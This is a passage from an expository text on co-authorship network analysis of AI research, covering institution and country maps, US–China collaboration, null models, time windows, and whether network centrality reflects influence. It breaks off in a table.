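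The same study found that both fields work on many of the same problems, including explaining AI decisions, benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to, weak governance, and teaching systems human values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed risks and remedies for each field and checked which ones each paper addressed. Even among disengaged papers, 17% of the topics in ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of the topics in safety papers came from the ethics list. One author classified the topics without an independent check, so the percentages are approximate.

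AI safety and AI ethics overlap more on some topics than others. Facial recognition and the right to challenge an automated decision appear almost only in ethics papers, and self-improving agents almost only in safety papers. About 20% of disengaged papers deal with robustness to attacks, but none of the 59 critical bridging papers do. The two fields overlap most directly on human values, where some papers use a safety method, such as training a model on people's preferences, to address the ethical question of whose preferences should count.

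### Separate teams, shared problems

Two groups can work on the same problem without writing papers together, and a co-authorship link shows only who wrote together. Suppose P1 and P4 are both about explaining a model's decisions. A to D want to know which parts of the model produced an answer, and E to G want rejected loan applicants to understand why they were rejected. Their topics overlap, but the only link between the groups is still D–E, which comes from a different paper.

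Teams usually form among people who share a laboratory, a supervisor or a grant, which need not follow topic boundaries. Ideas can also pass between the two fields without a joint paper, for example if F reads P1 and uses its method. Citations might record this borrowing, but 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection never refer to the other field. There is probably less borrowing than the shared problems would allow.

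The choice of labels also affects how the two findings fit together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort papers by conference and laboratory, so interpretability can appear in both safety and ethics and count as a shared problem. Roytburg and Miller put interpretability on their safety list, so an ethics researcher who works on it is classified as either mixed or safety.

A more direct test would be to take papers on one shared problem, such as explaining model decisions, and label their authors by where they usually publish. The analyst could then compare how often safety laboratories co-author papers with FAccT authors and with one another. If both kinds of collaboration are equally rare, the gap between safety and ethics may only reflect the usual separation between research groups.

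## Institutions, countries and change over time

A map of institutions or countries uses the same papers as a map of authors, but replaces each author with the place where they work. Two institutions are linked if both appear on at least one paper, and the link's weight is usually the number of such papers.

Suppose A, B and C in the nine-author network work at North University, D, E, H and I at South University, and F and G at a company. The table shows each employer's share of the authors on each paper:

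| Paper | North | South | Company | Link it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | – | North–South |
| P2 | 1 | – | – | none |
| P3 | – | 1 | – | none |
| P4 | – | 1/3 | 2/3 | South–Company |
| P5 | – | 1 | – | none |
| Papers, full credit | 2 | 4 | 1 | |
| Papers, fractional credit | 1.75 | 2.58 | 0.67 | |

The 11 links between authors become two links between employers, with South University in the middle. The map would look the same without P3, the only paper that connects the two groups of people. South would still appear to join North to the company even if D and E worked in different departments and had never met. H and I, who have no chain of co-authors to anyone else, now belong to the most central node. A path between institutions may therefore run through people who don't know each other, and this becomes more likely as institutions get larger.

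### Affiliations and company names

*A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication* (Li, Liu and Deng, 2013) is an early map of this kind, based on 610,051 articles from the database of the engineering society IEEE. The researchers converted 4,954,982 links between authors into 486,120 links between 29,820 organisations. The database gave only one affiliation per paper, so they assigned it to the first author. They also tried to separate the campuses of the University of California, but many authors had not named their campus. The university ranked first as a single node, and Tsinghua University in Beijing led only when the University of California was excluded.

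Authors with several affiliations cause the opposite problem, because one person can link two institutions, as Newman did with his two addresses. If B also lists West Institute as an employer, P1 and P2 link West to both North and South. Some universities have paid productive researchers employed elsewhere to list them as a second affiliation. These payments don't appear in the data, and a real part-time job would produce the same links.

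Honest double affiliations can also affect a ranking. Many French laboratories belong jointly to a university and to CNRS, the national research centre, so their papers name both. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (Börner, Scrivner and colleagues, 2020) listed CNRS and the university of the Côte d'Azur as the top two research organisations in AI. Some papers may well have counted for both.

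A ranking of companies can depend on what counts as one company. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Microsoft Research Asia first with 612 papers, Alibaba second with 544 and the rest of Microsoft third with 407. Merging the two Microsoft entries would give up to 1,019 papers, nearly twice Alibaba's total. For *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision*, Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos (2021) merged Microsoft's divisions after correcting the parsed details of more than half of their papers by hand. However, they note that Microsoft's Asian and European divisions mostly work with universities in their own regions, such as Tsinghua and ETH Zurich. A single Microsoft node would therefore appear to connect those two universities even if no one at Microsoft works with both.

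### Full and fractional credit

Full credit gives every institution or country on a paper one point. Fractional credit divides one point among them, usually by their shares of the authors. In Hung's example, a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France counts as 4/6 of a paper for the United States and 1/6 each for China and France. This keeps the total equal to the number of papers, but it doesn't specify how to count an author with jobs in two countries.

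Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used both methods to count papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from six American universities and five companies:

| | Universities | Companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 6,104 | 2,157 | 26% |
| Fractional credit | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |

The companies' share rises because company employees made up a larger part of the author lists on their papers. An appendix lists 3,140 and 1,272 for what seems to be the same fractional calculation, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the companies' share is still 29%.

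Other choices matter more for individual institutions. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to one institution, preferring the 11 they were studying, so an author employed by both Stanford and a university outside the study counted entirely for Stanford. They also counted Google and its laboratory DeepMind as one institution, which has 969 papers under fractional credit, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University's 878. Carnegie Mellon would probably have come first if Google and DeepMind had been counted separately. OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected the company's papers and research blog posts from its website. They did the same for OpenAI. This is better than leaving Anthropic out, but it gives the two companies credit for blog posts, which the study didn't collect from the universities.

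### Why large producers look central

Countries that publish a lot usually have many joint papers with other countries, so raw counts tend to put them at the center of the network. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* reports the most joint papers between the United States and China (1,054), followed by the United States and the United Kingdom (670).

Counts and percentages can rank the same collaborations differently. In 2021, Italy and France wrote 198 AI papers together, while Tunisia and France wrote 52. Those papers made up about 5% of Italy's 3,630 international collaborations and almost 15% of Tunisia's 352. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, by Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, gives this example and uses a null model to correct for size.

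Gallo and colleagues took 1,992,760 AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 from OpenAlex, leaving out those with no location. They built a separate network of countries for each year, weighting each link by the number of joint papers. They also built a parallel set of networks from citations between countries, including citations from a further 1,239,696 papers outside AI.

The null model keeps two facts about each country, its number of partner countries (degree, k) and its total number of collaborations (strength, s), and otherwise leaves partners to chance. Many random networks fit those totals. The method gives each possible network W a probability P(W), choosing the probabilities with the highest entropy,

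S = −Σ P(W) ln P(W), summed over all networks W,

on condition that each country's average k and s match the real ones. Maximising entropy spreads the probability as evenly as that condition allows, so the model assumes nothing else about who works with whom.

The solution gives each country two fitted numbers, x and y. For countries i and j, let X = x(i) × x(j) and Y = y(i) × y(j). Then

chance of at least one joint paper: p = XY / (1 − Y + XY)

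expected number of joint papers: E = p / (1 − Y).

If X is 0.5 and Y is 0.9, p is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 and E is 8.2. Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year and compared the real number of joint papers, w, with the random ones:

z = (w − E) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation across the random networks. In the example σ is about 9.4, so 30 joint papers would give a z of 2.3. They call a tie significant if its z averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021.

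For pairs with many joint papers, σ is about as large as E. A tie therefore needs roughly three times the expected number of papers to be significant, while a pair with no joint papers would score only about −1. This makes the model much better at detecting unusually strong ties than unusually weak ones. Like the rewiring in the study of safety and ethics, it also randomises links instead of papers, so it does not account for how one paper from five countries creates ten links at once.

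### Two poles

The United States has significant ties with 46 countries in South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China has them with 17, mostly neighbours or historical partners such as Pakistan, Vietnam and Hong Kong. (Hong Kong counts separately because OpenAlex follows international country codes.)

The United States and China have produced more joint AI papers since 2008 than any other pair of countries, and the number kept rising until 2021. Even so, the tie between them is not significant, because the number of joint papers expected from their size rose faster.

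Political rivalry can't be the only explanation for the gap. It had been growing since 2000, long before the US government began the China Initiative, which investigated researchers with links to China from 2018 to 2022. Europe's largest research producers, including Britain, Germany, France and Italy, also have no significant ties with one another, although they do with smaller neighbours. Researchers in large national systems may find enough partners at home.

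To find out how other countries had moved, Gallo and colleagues tracked two z-scores for each pair from 2000 to 2021, one for joint papers and one for citations. They smoothed each series over five years, rescaled it to run from −1 to 1, and used an algorithm to sort the paths into four typical shapes. "Scientific convergence" means that both scores rose, and "scientific divergence" that both fell. In the other two shapes, citations changed while collaboration moved the other way or stayed stable. These are their main groups among the 30 most productive countries:

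| Direction | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the US, away from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Towards China, away from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Towards China, no clear direction with the US | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
| Towards both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |

The groups show the direction in which each country moved, not its position. India, for example, moved away from the United States but still has a significant tie with it. The rescaling also puts small and large shifts in the same group, so Gallo and colleagues also calculate a speed, √(a² + b²), where a and b are the changes in the two scores.

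The last row is the least certain. Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a rewiring model that preserves each country's exact total, and found no country moving towards both poles. France, Israel and the Netherlands moved towards only one, and Canada, Italy and Japan towards neither. They trust the rewiring model less, with good reason, because it rarely swaps heavy links. It accepts a swap between two links with a probability of 1 divided by the product of their weights, so links of 1,000 and 500 papers would swap about once in 500,000 attempts. Still, their suggestion that European countries could act as bridges between the poles depends on the choice of null model. The gap between the United States and China, and the British and German move towards the United States, appear under every model they tried.

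Adding up citations in both directions also hides which country cites the other more. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which covers all of science, found that Chinese papers tend to cite American work far more than American papers cite Chinese work. It also found that countries' general preference for American over Chinese partners gradually reversed after 2010, so the shift towards China isn't confined to AI.

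### The United States and China since 2021

Growth in joint American and Chinese AI papers had almost stopped by 2021, the last year of AI papers in Gallo and colleagues' data. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 reported that these papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 but increased by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021. Joint American and Chinese papers in science as a whole fell by 5% in 2021, though the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, reported that AI was an exception.

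Later evidence suggests that international collaboration has declined in AI too. Comparing AI subfields, Li and colleagues found that the share of machine learning papers with authors in more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, which they attribute to less collaboration between China and the United States. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the researcher Marina Zhang says the share of joint Chinese and American publications has been falling in recent years.

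A country's share of papers with foreign co-authors can fall even when the number of those papers stays the same. If China's researchers write 100 papers, 30 of them with foreign partners, and then add 100 purely domestic ones, the international share drops from 30% to 15%. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) argues that growth in domestic papers largely explains the fall in China's international share. Between 2018 and 2022, that share fell in all 20 fields it examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. Restrictions aimed at sensitive technology should have affected engineering more than psychology. This is a strong argument about Chinese science in general, but it doesn't rule out a political effect on one pair of countries in one field. Analysts should therefore report the number of joint papers as well as the share.

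Migration can also change the count. Country nodes show where people work, not where they come from. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that researchers originally from China contribute at least as much to leading American AI research as those from the United States. If a researcher from China who works in the United States writes papers with a colleague in Beijing, the map shows a tie between the two countries. If that researcher then moves to Beijing, the tie disappears, although the two still work together.

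Legislation may also affect future co-authorship maps. *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that members of the US Congress introduced a bill in May 2026 that would stop researchers from using federal funds to write papers with blacklisted Chinese institutions.

Separation between China and the U.S. may reduce the impact of their AI research. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, found that joint papers receive more citations than papers from either country without the other. Collaboration may well improve the work, but the difference could also arise because strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, and because a paper with authors in two countries has colleagues in both who might cite it.

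### Yearly and cumulative networks

The time window can create or remove a bridge. Suppose P1 and P2 appeared in 2021, P3 in 2022, and P4 and P5 in 2023. A cumulative network for 2021 to 2023 includes all nine authors, and D has a betweenness of 9. In separate yearly networks, D's betweenness is always 0 because no single year contains a path from A to F. In a network covering only 2022 and 2023, E is the bridge, with a betweenness of 2.

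Cumulative networks never lose a link, so an author's number of co-authors can never fall, even after the author retires. Yearly networks show change better, but they break up long partnerships that skip a year. A moving window of several years is usually a reasonable compromise, provided the analyst tries more than one length.

Börner and colleagues built cumulative networks for 1998 to 2017 from papers that listed "artificial intelligence", "robotics" or "internet of things" (everyday devices connected to the internet) as a keyword. The largest component held 60% of authors in robotics and 48% in the internet of things, but only 11% in AI. AI researchers are unlikely to be that isolated, because specialists often don't list such a general keyword and the search probably missed many of the papers that connect them.

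Kotseruba and colleagues used yearly networks for 14,686 papers from five computer vision conferences between 2010 and 2019:

| | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 439 | 767 |
| Share in largest component | 60% | 88% |
| Companies | 20 | over 200 |
| Papers by companies and universities together | 15% | 37% |
| Top 100 authors with a company affiliation | 20% | nearly 60% |

Accumulation can't explain this growth, because each year is counted separately. In 2010 Microsoft was the only company among the ten organisations with the highest PageRank. By 2019 there were four: Google, Facebook, SenseTime and Tencent. The last row of the table probably exaggerates the change in who leads the field, because it also ranks authors by PageRank, which roughly follows the number of co-authors. Joint papers by companies and universities averaged six authors in 2019, compared with 4.5 for purely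 academic papers, so authors who worked with companies gained more co-authors per paper.

### Keywords and false growth

Keyword maps, which link terms that occur on the same paper, can show how topics change. Li, Liu and Deng built one from the 1,000 most common keywords in the articles they studied. About 54% of all possible pairs were linked, so a link alone revealed very little, and the useful information was in the link weights. They used an algorithm to sort the keywords into subfields but had to correct 65 assignments by hand.

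Börner and colleagues also looked for bursts, which are sudden increases in how often a term appears. They found 89 in AI papers and 161 in grants from the US National Science Foundation, with only eight terms in both lists, including "big data", "deep learning" and "machine learning". A burst can mean that a subject is new, or that people have a new name for an old one. Short terms can also be ambiguous. Börner and colleagues removed 64 keywords in which "IoT" did not mean the internet of things, including "interocular transfer", a term from vision research.

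Better database coverage can look like growth in collaboration. Suppose 1,000 papers a year each have two authors from different institutions, and a database records half of all author affiliations. If the gaps are random, it will list both affiliations for only 250 papers. If coverage improves to 90%, that number rises to 810, so recorded collaboration more than triples even though actual collaboration hasn't changed.

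Comparing figures from different sources carries the same risk. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* found that 53.8% of AI articles from 1991 to 2020 involved two or more organisations, while a report covered in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) puts the share at about 60%. The share may have risen, but a different choice of papers could easily explain the six-point difference.

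Even one database can change between downloads. Hung used figures from late 2025 for one part of his study and early 2026 for another, and warns that the values for the same year can differ. He treats 2025 as provisional because papers from the end of the year may not have reached OpenAlex. These problems are too small to explain his main result, that China's share of AI papers rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, but they could easily produce a year-to-year change of one percentage point. An analyst can reduce the risk by taking every year from the same download, leaving out the latest year, and checking the trend on a fixed list of conferences.

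### Did language models change who works together?

Control groups offer another way to separate a real change from a general trend. Li, Dinh and colleagues (2024), in *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall*, compared 59,293 papers about large language models with 70,945 on machine learning and 73,110 on other subjects, all from October 2018 to September 2024. They measured how widely each paper's authors were spread over institutions with

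H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the institutions on the paper,

where p is an institution's share of the authors. With the employers from the start of this section, P2 scores 0 because both authors are at North University, P1 scores 0.81 and P4 scores 0.92. They did the same for university departments.

They then took the change in average H for language model papers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and subtracted the change for the control papers. By this measure, collaboration became more diverse in computer science and social science, both between institutions and between departments. Diversity also rose between institutions in the health professions and decision science, and between departments in biochemistry. It fell in economics and finance, and there was no clear effect in medicine.

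Li, Dinh and colleagues attribute these changes to ChatGPT, but the control groups can't correct for a change in what counts as a language model paper. Before ChatGPT, most were technical studies of models such as Google's BERT. Afterwards, many tested a chatbot on some professional task. Different people write those papers, and they may always have worked in more mixed teams. Team size also affects H, which is 1 for two authors at different institutions and 3 for eight authors at eight institutions. The study had complete institution data for only about half of its language model papers. In most fields, the typical paper still came from a single institution or department.

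Its network analysis seems to contain a more basic mistake. Stanford University has the most partner institutions, with 342, but the five institutions with the highest betweenness include a Spanish construction research institute and the Heilongjiang Academy of Sciences in China. Li, Dinh and colleagues interpret these five as key bridges and as a sign that research on language models has become more democratic. All five have a betweenness of exactly 0.500, while the highest score in the machine learning network is 0.019. The top closeness score is only 0.022 in the language model network but 0.500 in both control networks, where the Heilongjiang Academy appears again. Somebody probably swapped the betweenness and closeness columns for language models. If so, University College London and the University of Waterloo are the main bridges, and the small institutes lead only on closeness, most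 likely because they belong to tiny components, as nodes H and I do.

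## Does a central position show influence?

"Driving a field" can mean at least five things, and a researcher may do one of them without the others.

| Meaning | What would show it | Does a co-authorship network record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing much | Number of papers | Yes, for papers in the corpus |
| Being cited | References in other people's papers | No |
| Connecting groups | Projects or introductions that would not otherwise have happened | Partly, through betweenness |
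| Setting the agenda | Other researchers taking up a problem or method | No |
| Changing what others do | A difference between their work with and without this person | No |

In the nine-author network, A, B, D and E have the most papers, with two each, and D and E connect the two groups. If F had the idea behind P4 and the whole field now uses it, then F has set the agenda, even though F's scores are among the lowest in the larger component.

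Studies that treat central authors as influential rely on four premises, which they seldom state:

1. People who share a paper have worked together.
2. Ideas, help and opportunities travel mainly along such links.
3. People in central positions pass on or control more of what travels.
4. Their position changes other people's work, and isn't just a result of their earlier success.

Honorary authors and very long author lists weaken the first premise. In *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks*, Staudt, Schumm and colleagues (2013) questioned the next two. They saw no clear reason why academic influence should mainly mean the ability to mediate between others, and pointed out that information may travel through a network quite different from co-authorship.

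Few studies test the premises directly. Most check whether central authors also stand out in some other way, such as by serving on committees or being cited.

### Committees and invitations

In *Co-Authorship Networks in the Digital Library Research Community*, Liu, Bollen and colleagues (2005) compared author rankings with membership of the programme committees that choose papers for conferences. Their network covered 759 papers by 1,567 authors on digital libraries, which are searchable online collections. For each of five measures, they counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked authors had served on a committee between 1994 and 2004.

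They invented one of the measures, AuthorRank. It works like PageRank, except that authors pass more of their score to closer collaborators, using the same fractional weights as Newman.

Closeness did worst, with only six committee members among its top 50 authors. Degree was mediocre. According to the study's summary, PageRank and AuthorRank have "clear advantages" over the other three measures, but in the results section betweenness also did well.

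The number of papers an author wrote could explain much of this. Fourteen authors had each written at least eight. Going by the published lists, PageRank and AuthorRank each put 13 of them in the top 20, betweenness 10, degree 9 and closeness 6. The measures came in much the same order in the committee test, so counting papers might have found committee members about as well.

For AuthorRank, there is also a mathematical reason. Without the random jumps, an author's score within a component is proportional to the sum of their fractional weights, which equals their number of co-authored papers.

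Committee membership is also an imperfect sign of standing, because organisers tend to invite people they know, who may well include their co-authors. The papers and the committees come from the same decade, so the comparison can't show whether people were central before they joined a committee.

Staudt and colleagues compared researchers invited to Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts small computer science seminars, with other authors. The median invitee's eigenvector centrality was about 16 times that of the median author outside the group. But most authors in a large database have written very little, so almost any group of established researchers would score far above the median.

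A central position may not show influence. Diane Crawford came first in their ranking of some 850,000 computer scientists, probably because Crawford was for many years an editor at the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, and DBLP lists editorial columns as publications.

### Central authors and cited authors

Yan and Ding (2010), in *Applying centrality measures to impact analysis*, compared centrality with citations. They used 10,344 papers from 16 journals in library and information science, published from 1988 to 2007, and ranked the 2,197 authors in the largest component. All four centralities they tested were correlated with citations. Betweenness had the highest correlation, 0.53, and closeness the lowest, 0.24. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relationship.)

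The seven most cited authors all had low centrality. Five of them had written a paper together that had 1,275 citations and introduced latent semantic analysis, a way of matching documents by meaning instead of exact words. Three of the five had no other paper in the corpus and ranked 1,845th on closeness. Charles Oppenheim, by contrast, ranked first on PageRank but 36th on citations.

Yan and Ding explain that the seven researchers had few papers in the 16 journals studied, so a wider corpus would have made some of them more central. Even so, one paper can change a field without giving its authors many co-authors.

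In *Two Decades of Network Science*, Molontay and Nagy (2019) report a strong correlation between centrality and citations among 52,406 researchers who study networks. Albert-László Barabási, the most cited, ranked fourth on betweenness. But W. Wang ranked seventh on betweenness and 1,840th on citations. Molontay and Nagy could not separate people with the same name, so the W. Wang entry may be another merged record that appears to connect separate groups.

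None of these comparisons holds the number of papers constant. Authors who write more papers usually collect more citations and more co-authors, so the two would be correlated even if position did nothing. A partial correlation estimates how much remains after allowing for a third quantity:

partial correlation = (r(b,c) − r(b,p) × r(c,p)) / √[(1 − r(b,p)²) × (1 − r(c,p)²)],

where b is betweenness, c is citations and p is the number of papers. Yan and Ding found r(b,c) = 0.53 but did not publish the other two correlations. If these were 0.7 for betweenness and 0.6 for citations, the 0.53 would shrink to 0.19. If they were 0.75 and 0.7, almost nothing would remain. Both pairs are guesses, but neither is extreme.

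### Citations at AI conferences

Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, made a more careful attempt with AI papers. They collected 17,942 papers published between 2005 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. For each paper, they calculated the authors' centrality using only earlier papers, then compared it with the paper's citation percentile, which is its rank by citations among papers from the same year.

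These are the correlations beside those from library science:

| Measure | Authors in library science | Papers at AI conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| PageRank | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Degree | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Closeness | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The order is exactly reversed. The studies cover different fields and periods, but they also count different things. Yan and Ding added up each author's citations, and that total grows with every paper. Betweenness also depends on the number of papers. An author with only one paper has a betweenness of 0, because all their co-authors are linked to one another. Jie and colleagues looked at one paper at a time, which removes the advantage of having written more papers. The reversal suggests that the number of papers accounts for much of the 0.53.

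Earlier studies disagree too. According to Jie and colleagues, Biscaro and Giupponi found in 2014 that citations increased with an author's degree but decreased with their betweenness.

Jie and colleagues also proposed a new measure, Harmonic Closeness with Temporal and Collaboration Count Decay (HCTCD):

HCTCD of i = [Σ (1/d(i,j)) × e^(−αt + βc)] / (N − 1), summed over all other authors j,

where d(i,j) is the distance between i and j, t is the number of years since they last wrote together, c is their number of joint papers, and N is the number of authors. Jie and colleagues expected old collaborations to count for less, and each further joint paper to add less than the one before.

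The best-fitting values, α = −0.2 and β = 0.45, do the opposite. Despite the "decay" in the measure's name, a link's value grows with time, so a partnership that ended five years ago counts 2.7 times as much as a current one. Each further joint paper multiplies a link's value by 1.57. HCTCD also hardly differs from ordinary closeness. The two have a correlation of 0.96 and predict citations about equally well.

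The main test used papers from 2015 to 2020 and controlled for the conference, the year, the number of authors, and the lengths of the title and abstract. It also controlled for the predictions of a language model trained to estimate citations from a paper's title and abstract. Together these controls explained 60.45% of the variation in citation percentile. Adding HCTCD raised that to 60.83%.

This gain of 0.4 percentage points is statistically significant but tiny, and it may understate what centrality adds. The language model was trained on most of the same papers and their citations, so its output could partly reflect memorized answers, leaving less for centrality to explain. In a separate prediction test, adding centrality reduced the error by 2.4% to 4.8%, which is still a small improvement.

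Jie and colleagues also examined papers with a co-author whose centrality was at least 50% higher than the first author's. Other things being equal, having such a co-author was associated with a gain of about 2.4 percentile points for a paper in the middle of the ranking, with a margin of error running from nearly zero to almost five points. (This conversion assumes a logistic model, which fits the published coefficients better than the probit model described in the study.)

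They attribute this gain partly to honorary authorship, but they had no data on who contributed what, so they can't rule out that a well-connected co-author improved the paper.

The study's subtitle says that centrality "drives" citation disparities. The study calculates centrality from earlier papers, so a paper's later citations can't have raised its authors' earlier centrality. But the analysis doesn't control for the authors' previous papers, citations or employers. A researcher at a rich laboratory with a good record could easily have both more co-authors and more citations. It would be fairer to say that centrality slightly improves predictions of citation disparities, and Jie and colleagues acknowledge limits on what they can say about causes.

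### Women and men in central positions

Hajibabaei and colleagues used success to predict position, rather than the reverse, separately for the 30,771 women and 84,946 men in their network of AI researchers.

Men had a higher average degree and betweenness. The medians were the same for both sexes, so the gap probably comes from a few very central men. Women had a higher average closeness, and the study calls people with high closeness "local influencers".

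That label is doubtful because the study's closeness formula counts only the people an author can reach, which favours isolated teams like H and I. Women's higher closeness could therefore mean that more of them are in such teams. The study also left out authors whose gender its software couldn't determine. This probably removed many people with Chinese names in Pinyin, along with any paths through them.

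A machine learning model then predicted who would be in the top 5% on each measure. For degree, the best predictor among men was the number of papers. Among women, it was the average rank of the journals they published in, and the number of papers came fifth. This may be because women need stronger publications to attract the same number of collaborators, or because women and men work in different branches of AI with different publishing habits.

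The number of co-authors and the number of papers were the best predictors of betweenness for both sexes. People with high betweenness also tended to work in smaller teams, which suggests that they bridge groups through many separate projects rather than a few papers with long author lists.

Hajibabaei and colleagues note that these associations don't establish causation. All the figures cover the same 20 years, so we can't tell whether people became central before or after they published well.

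### Success attracts co-authors

Suppose E writes a celebrated paper in 2021, and 20 people then ask to work with E. By 2024, E has many citations and many co-authors. A co-authorship map covering 2021 to 2024 shows both, and an analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that E's connections made the work famous.

The sociologist Robert Merton called a broader version of this the Matthew effect: scientists who are already recognized attract more recognition and resources. An analyst can partly allow for it by comparing authors who had similar papers, citations and employers at the start, then checking whether the more central ones did better afterwards. Some differences would remain, because researchers choose their collaborators for reasons that databases don't record.

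A better test would use a change in the network that is unrelated to anyone's talent. Seminars are one possible source of such a change. Staudt and colleagues checked whether seminars at Dagstuhl had led participants to write more papers together, and found no significant change in the network. The sudden death of a well-known scientist is a much larger shock.

### When a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. They identified 5,267 of their co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died. They then compared how the two groups' output changed, weighting each paper by how often other papers cited its journal.

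The co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the matched group. Some of that fall was in papers written with the star, but output without the star also fell, by about 5%. The loss became clear after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovering. Because the deaths were unexpected, the co-authors' own choices are hard to credit as the explanation. This is good evidence that some scientists influence the work of others.

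But the study defined its stars by funding, citations, patents, prizes and similar honours, not by centrality. To learn what made a star's death costly, Azoulay and colleagues compared groups of co-authors. The percentages below come from their published coefficients:

| Group of co-authors | Change in this group | Change in other co-authors | Evidence of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star in the top quarter for betweenness | −9% | −6% | Not significant |
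| Star in the top quarter for funding | −9% | −7% | Not significant |
| Star in the top quarter for citations | −11% | −3% | Weak |
| Research topics closest to the star's | −17% | −6% | Just significant |
| Always in the middle of the author list, as was the star | +1% | −9% | Weak |

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas, rather than someone who controlled access to money or contacts. The pattern fits that explanation, but the evidence against an effect of betweenness is not strong. The margin of error allows for an extra loss of about 11% among co-authors of the most central stars. The study also measured betweenness in a network of elite scientists only, so it compares highly successful people with each other and provides little evidence about everyone else.

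The last row bears on whether a shared paper means a working relationship. Co-authors whose names appeared only in the middle of the list, alongside a star also in the middle, seem to have lost nothing when the star died.

A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015), looked beyond co-authors to the fields of 452 star life scientists who died at the height of their careers. It defined each field by the subject of its papers instead of by who had worked together. After a star's death, collaborators published far fewer papers in the field. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their new papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

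The stars may therefore have influenced outsiders by discouraging them from entering the field. A co-authorship map can't show this influence, because those outsiders have no link to the stars. Such influence also suggests that driving a field isn't always good for it.

AI may work differently. *Superstar Extinction* covers deaths between 1979 and 2003, and warns that collaboration may follow other rules in fields where progress depends on expensive equipment. Much of AI research now depends on costly computing. When a leading researcher leaves a company, colleagues may lose a source of ideas but keep the computers, while the researcher may lose access to them.

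### Other signs of influence

Several other kinds of evidence can show who drives AI research:

| Evidence | What it is good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Work that other authors use or discuss | Gives every co-author full credit |
| Authorship of notable AI models | People who build important systems, including at companies | Long author lists hide who did what |
| Awards | Work that experts think set the agenda | Arrives late and goes to few people |
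| Surveys of experts | Mentors, critics and others whose help led to no joint paper | Favours familiar names |
| Funding | People who can start projects and hire others | Measures resources, not results |
| Computing power | Organisations that can train large models | Reveals little about individuals |

Citations come closest to measuring how much others use a researcher's ideas, but they share some faults with co-authorship maps. In Molontay and Nagy's data, the researcher with 8,930 citations ranked 26th and the one with 8,548 ranked 294th. Hundreds of people are unlikely to have reached such similar totals independently. Most of them probably co-authored the same highly cited paper, and each got credit for all of its citations.

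A citation can also be a criticism. Jie and colleagues cite a study by Catalini and colleagues, who found that negative citations often concern high-quality findings.

Awards can reflect influence that doesn't show up in counts, but they come slowly. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun received the 2018 Turing Award partly for work from the 1980s. An analyst who relied on awards would have missed them during the decades when their ideas were unfashionable.

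Records of models and computing power matter more in AI than they would in most sciences because they can identify a company that trains a leading system and publishes nothing about its methods. But they link the system only to an organisation, so finding the people responsible requires checking author lists or asking employees.

Surveys are the only source in the table that lets an analyst ask about influence directly. The analyst could ask researchers whose work had changed what they did in the past year, and why. The answers would include colleagues who gave crucial advice and rivals who prompted a new experiment. But people forget, and they tend to name those who are already famous, so a survey should also record how well known each named person is.

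It may be best to keep these sources separate. Azoulay and colleagues counted a scientist as elite for meeting any one of their seven criteria, which produced a list of 10,349 people, about 5% of the field. A similar list for AI would be long, but it would include someone who built an important system and wrote few papers, whereas averaging several scores would probably rank that person lower. The list would also avoid the need to choose weights, which TOPSIS requires.

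### Rankings in hiring and funding

Researchers who produce these rankings often suggest using them to evaluate people. Liu and colleagues propose that PageRank or AuthorRank could "objectively guide" the choice of programme committees. Yan and Ding think centrality could at least supplement other indicators of impact. Jie and colleagues go further, advising funders to add team measures such as HCTCD to their criteria and universities to consider collaboration measures in promotions.

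That last proposal conflicts with the study's own argument. Jie and colleagues present centrality as an unfair advantage that brings citations regardless of a paper's content. A funder who rewarded centrality would add to that advantage, because well-funded teams could then hire more people, gain more co-authors and score even higher in the next round.

A ranking that affects careers also gives people a reason to change their scores. Suppose the authors of P1 add F to their paper as a favour. F now has links to A, B, C and D as well as to E and G:

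| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
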